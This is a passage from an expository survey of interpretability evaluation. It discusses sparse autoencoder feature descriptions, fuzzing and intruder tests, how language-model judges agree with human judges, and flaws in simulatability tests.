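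A description can score well and still be incomplete. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) took directions that scored at least 0.9 and had a language model write new texts that should activate them. Human raters found 79% of the texts that failed to do so indistinguishable from texts that did activate the direction, close to the 83% for real examples. Someone who had learned the direction's meaning from examples would therefore have wrongly expected those texts to activate it.

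The way a test is built can also reveal the answer. In a variant called fuzzing, the test highlights some words in each passage, and a judge says whether they fit the description. Chen examined stored fuzzing tests and found that the wrong passages usually had more highlighted words. A rule that only counted highlights, given the number in the wrong passages, scored 96.9%, while the language models that read the descriptions scored 83.8%. When Chen removed this clue, the one original judge available for retesting scored almost the same, so that judge probably hadn't relied on it. The published rankings may still be right, but the scores alone are weak evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

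### Scoring without a description

A direction can also get a low score because its description is bad, even if people could easily recognise what activates it. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) leaves out the description so that its quality can't affect the score. The judge sees five short texts, four of which activate the direction, and has to pick out the one that doesn't.

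The two researchers did this themselves for 105 directions in a small language model and found the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. About a third of the directions scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. They also tried a version that needs fewer resources, in which a small model checks whether the activating texts resemble each other more than they resemble other texts.

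By this standard, people only have to recognise a feature to understand it, not name it, so a concept nobody has a word for can still pass. But recognising when a feature is active doesn't tell anyone what the model uses it for.

### Do these scores say anything about people?

In the intruder test, Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for directions had a correlation of 0.83 with human scores. Detection, a common way to score autoencoders, had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores. People usually did better than Claude, so Claude wasn't finding patterns that people couldn't see. But the human judges had designed the test, so ordinary readers may do worse.

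Other comparisons of language models with people vary widely in their results. In *C²R* (2026), three people agreed with GPT-5-mini on 97.3% of predictions about which texts activate a direction, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) compared a language model with three psychologists on 723 candidate features. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists 138, but both accepted only 103 of the same features. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model's predictions matched people's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The language models also gained far more accuracy from the explanations than people did, 15 to 30 points on average.

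The pattern makes sense if language models substitute well for people in matching a text to a short description, but less well in tasks that require expert judgement or predicting what another model will do. A language model may already be able to do the other model's task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the answers of text classifiers that were wrong on half of the examples. A language model that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets, so they made many of the classifiers' mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

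Hiding the names of the classes created another loophole. Poché and colleagues made a fake explanation that gave the class name, such as "surgeon" for Class 0, as the concept. It beat every real method because it showed the language model what the hidden labels meant. They recommend including a fake explanation like this in every such test.

Machine-only synonyms, such as Gemma's "lack", are another problem, because a description that contains one might help a language model but not a person. A high score from a language model shows that the explanation contains usable information, but only a test with people can show whether they can use it.

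### When understanding and faithfulness conflict

People can also predict a model's outputs without knowing how it produces them. Of the 23 people in Baer and colleagues' study who predicted well with accurate heat maps, only 12 said that the AI looked for peaks and valleys. Nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned the pattern without being able to describe it, but a test that only counts correct predictions can't distinguish them from people who were wrong about it.

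A simulatability test can score a false explanation above a true one. If a zebra classifier responds only to striped texture, someone who believes the rule "striped and shaped like a horse" will still predict nearly all its answers on ordinary wildlife photos. A true account made of 300 numbered directions probably wouldn't help the same person predict them. A test that compares explanations with the model's own steps would score the true account higher, even if it contained 300,000 directions.

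Researchers can make the false rule less likely to score best by choosing better photos. A photo of a striped sofa would expose it, because the person would predict "not a zebra" and the classifier would output "zebra". This is another reason to include the model's mistakes, as Hase and Bansal did. But the most revealing photos are easiest to find when researchers already suspect what the classifier responds to.

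Better photos don't make the 300 directions easier to read. If volunteers learn nothing from the directions in 20 minutes, the explanation has failed for them, but other people might understand the directions with more time and better teaching, as the grandmasters seem to have done with some of AlphaZero's concepts.
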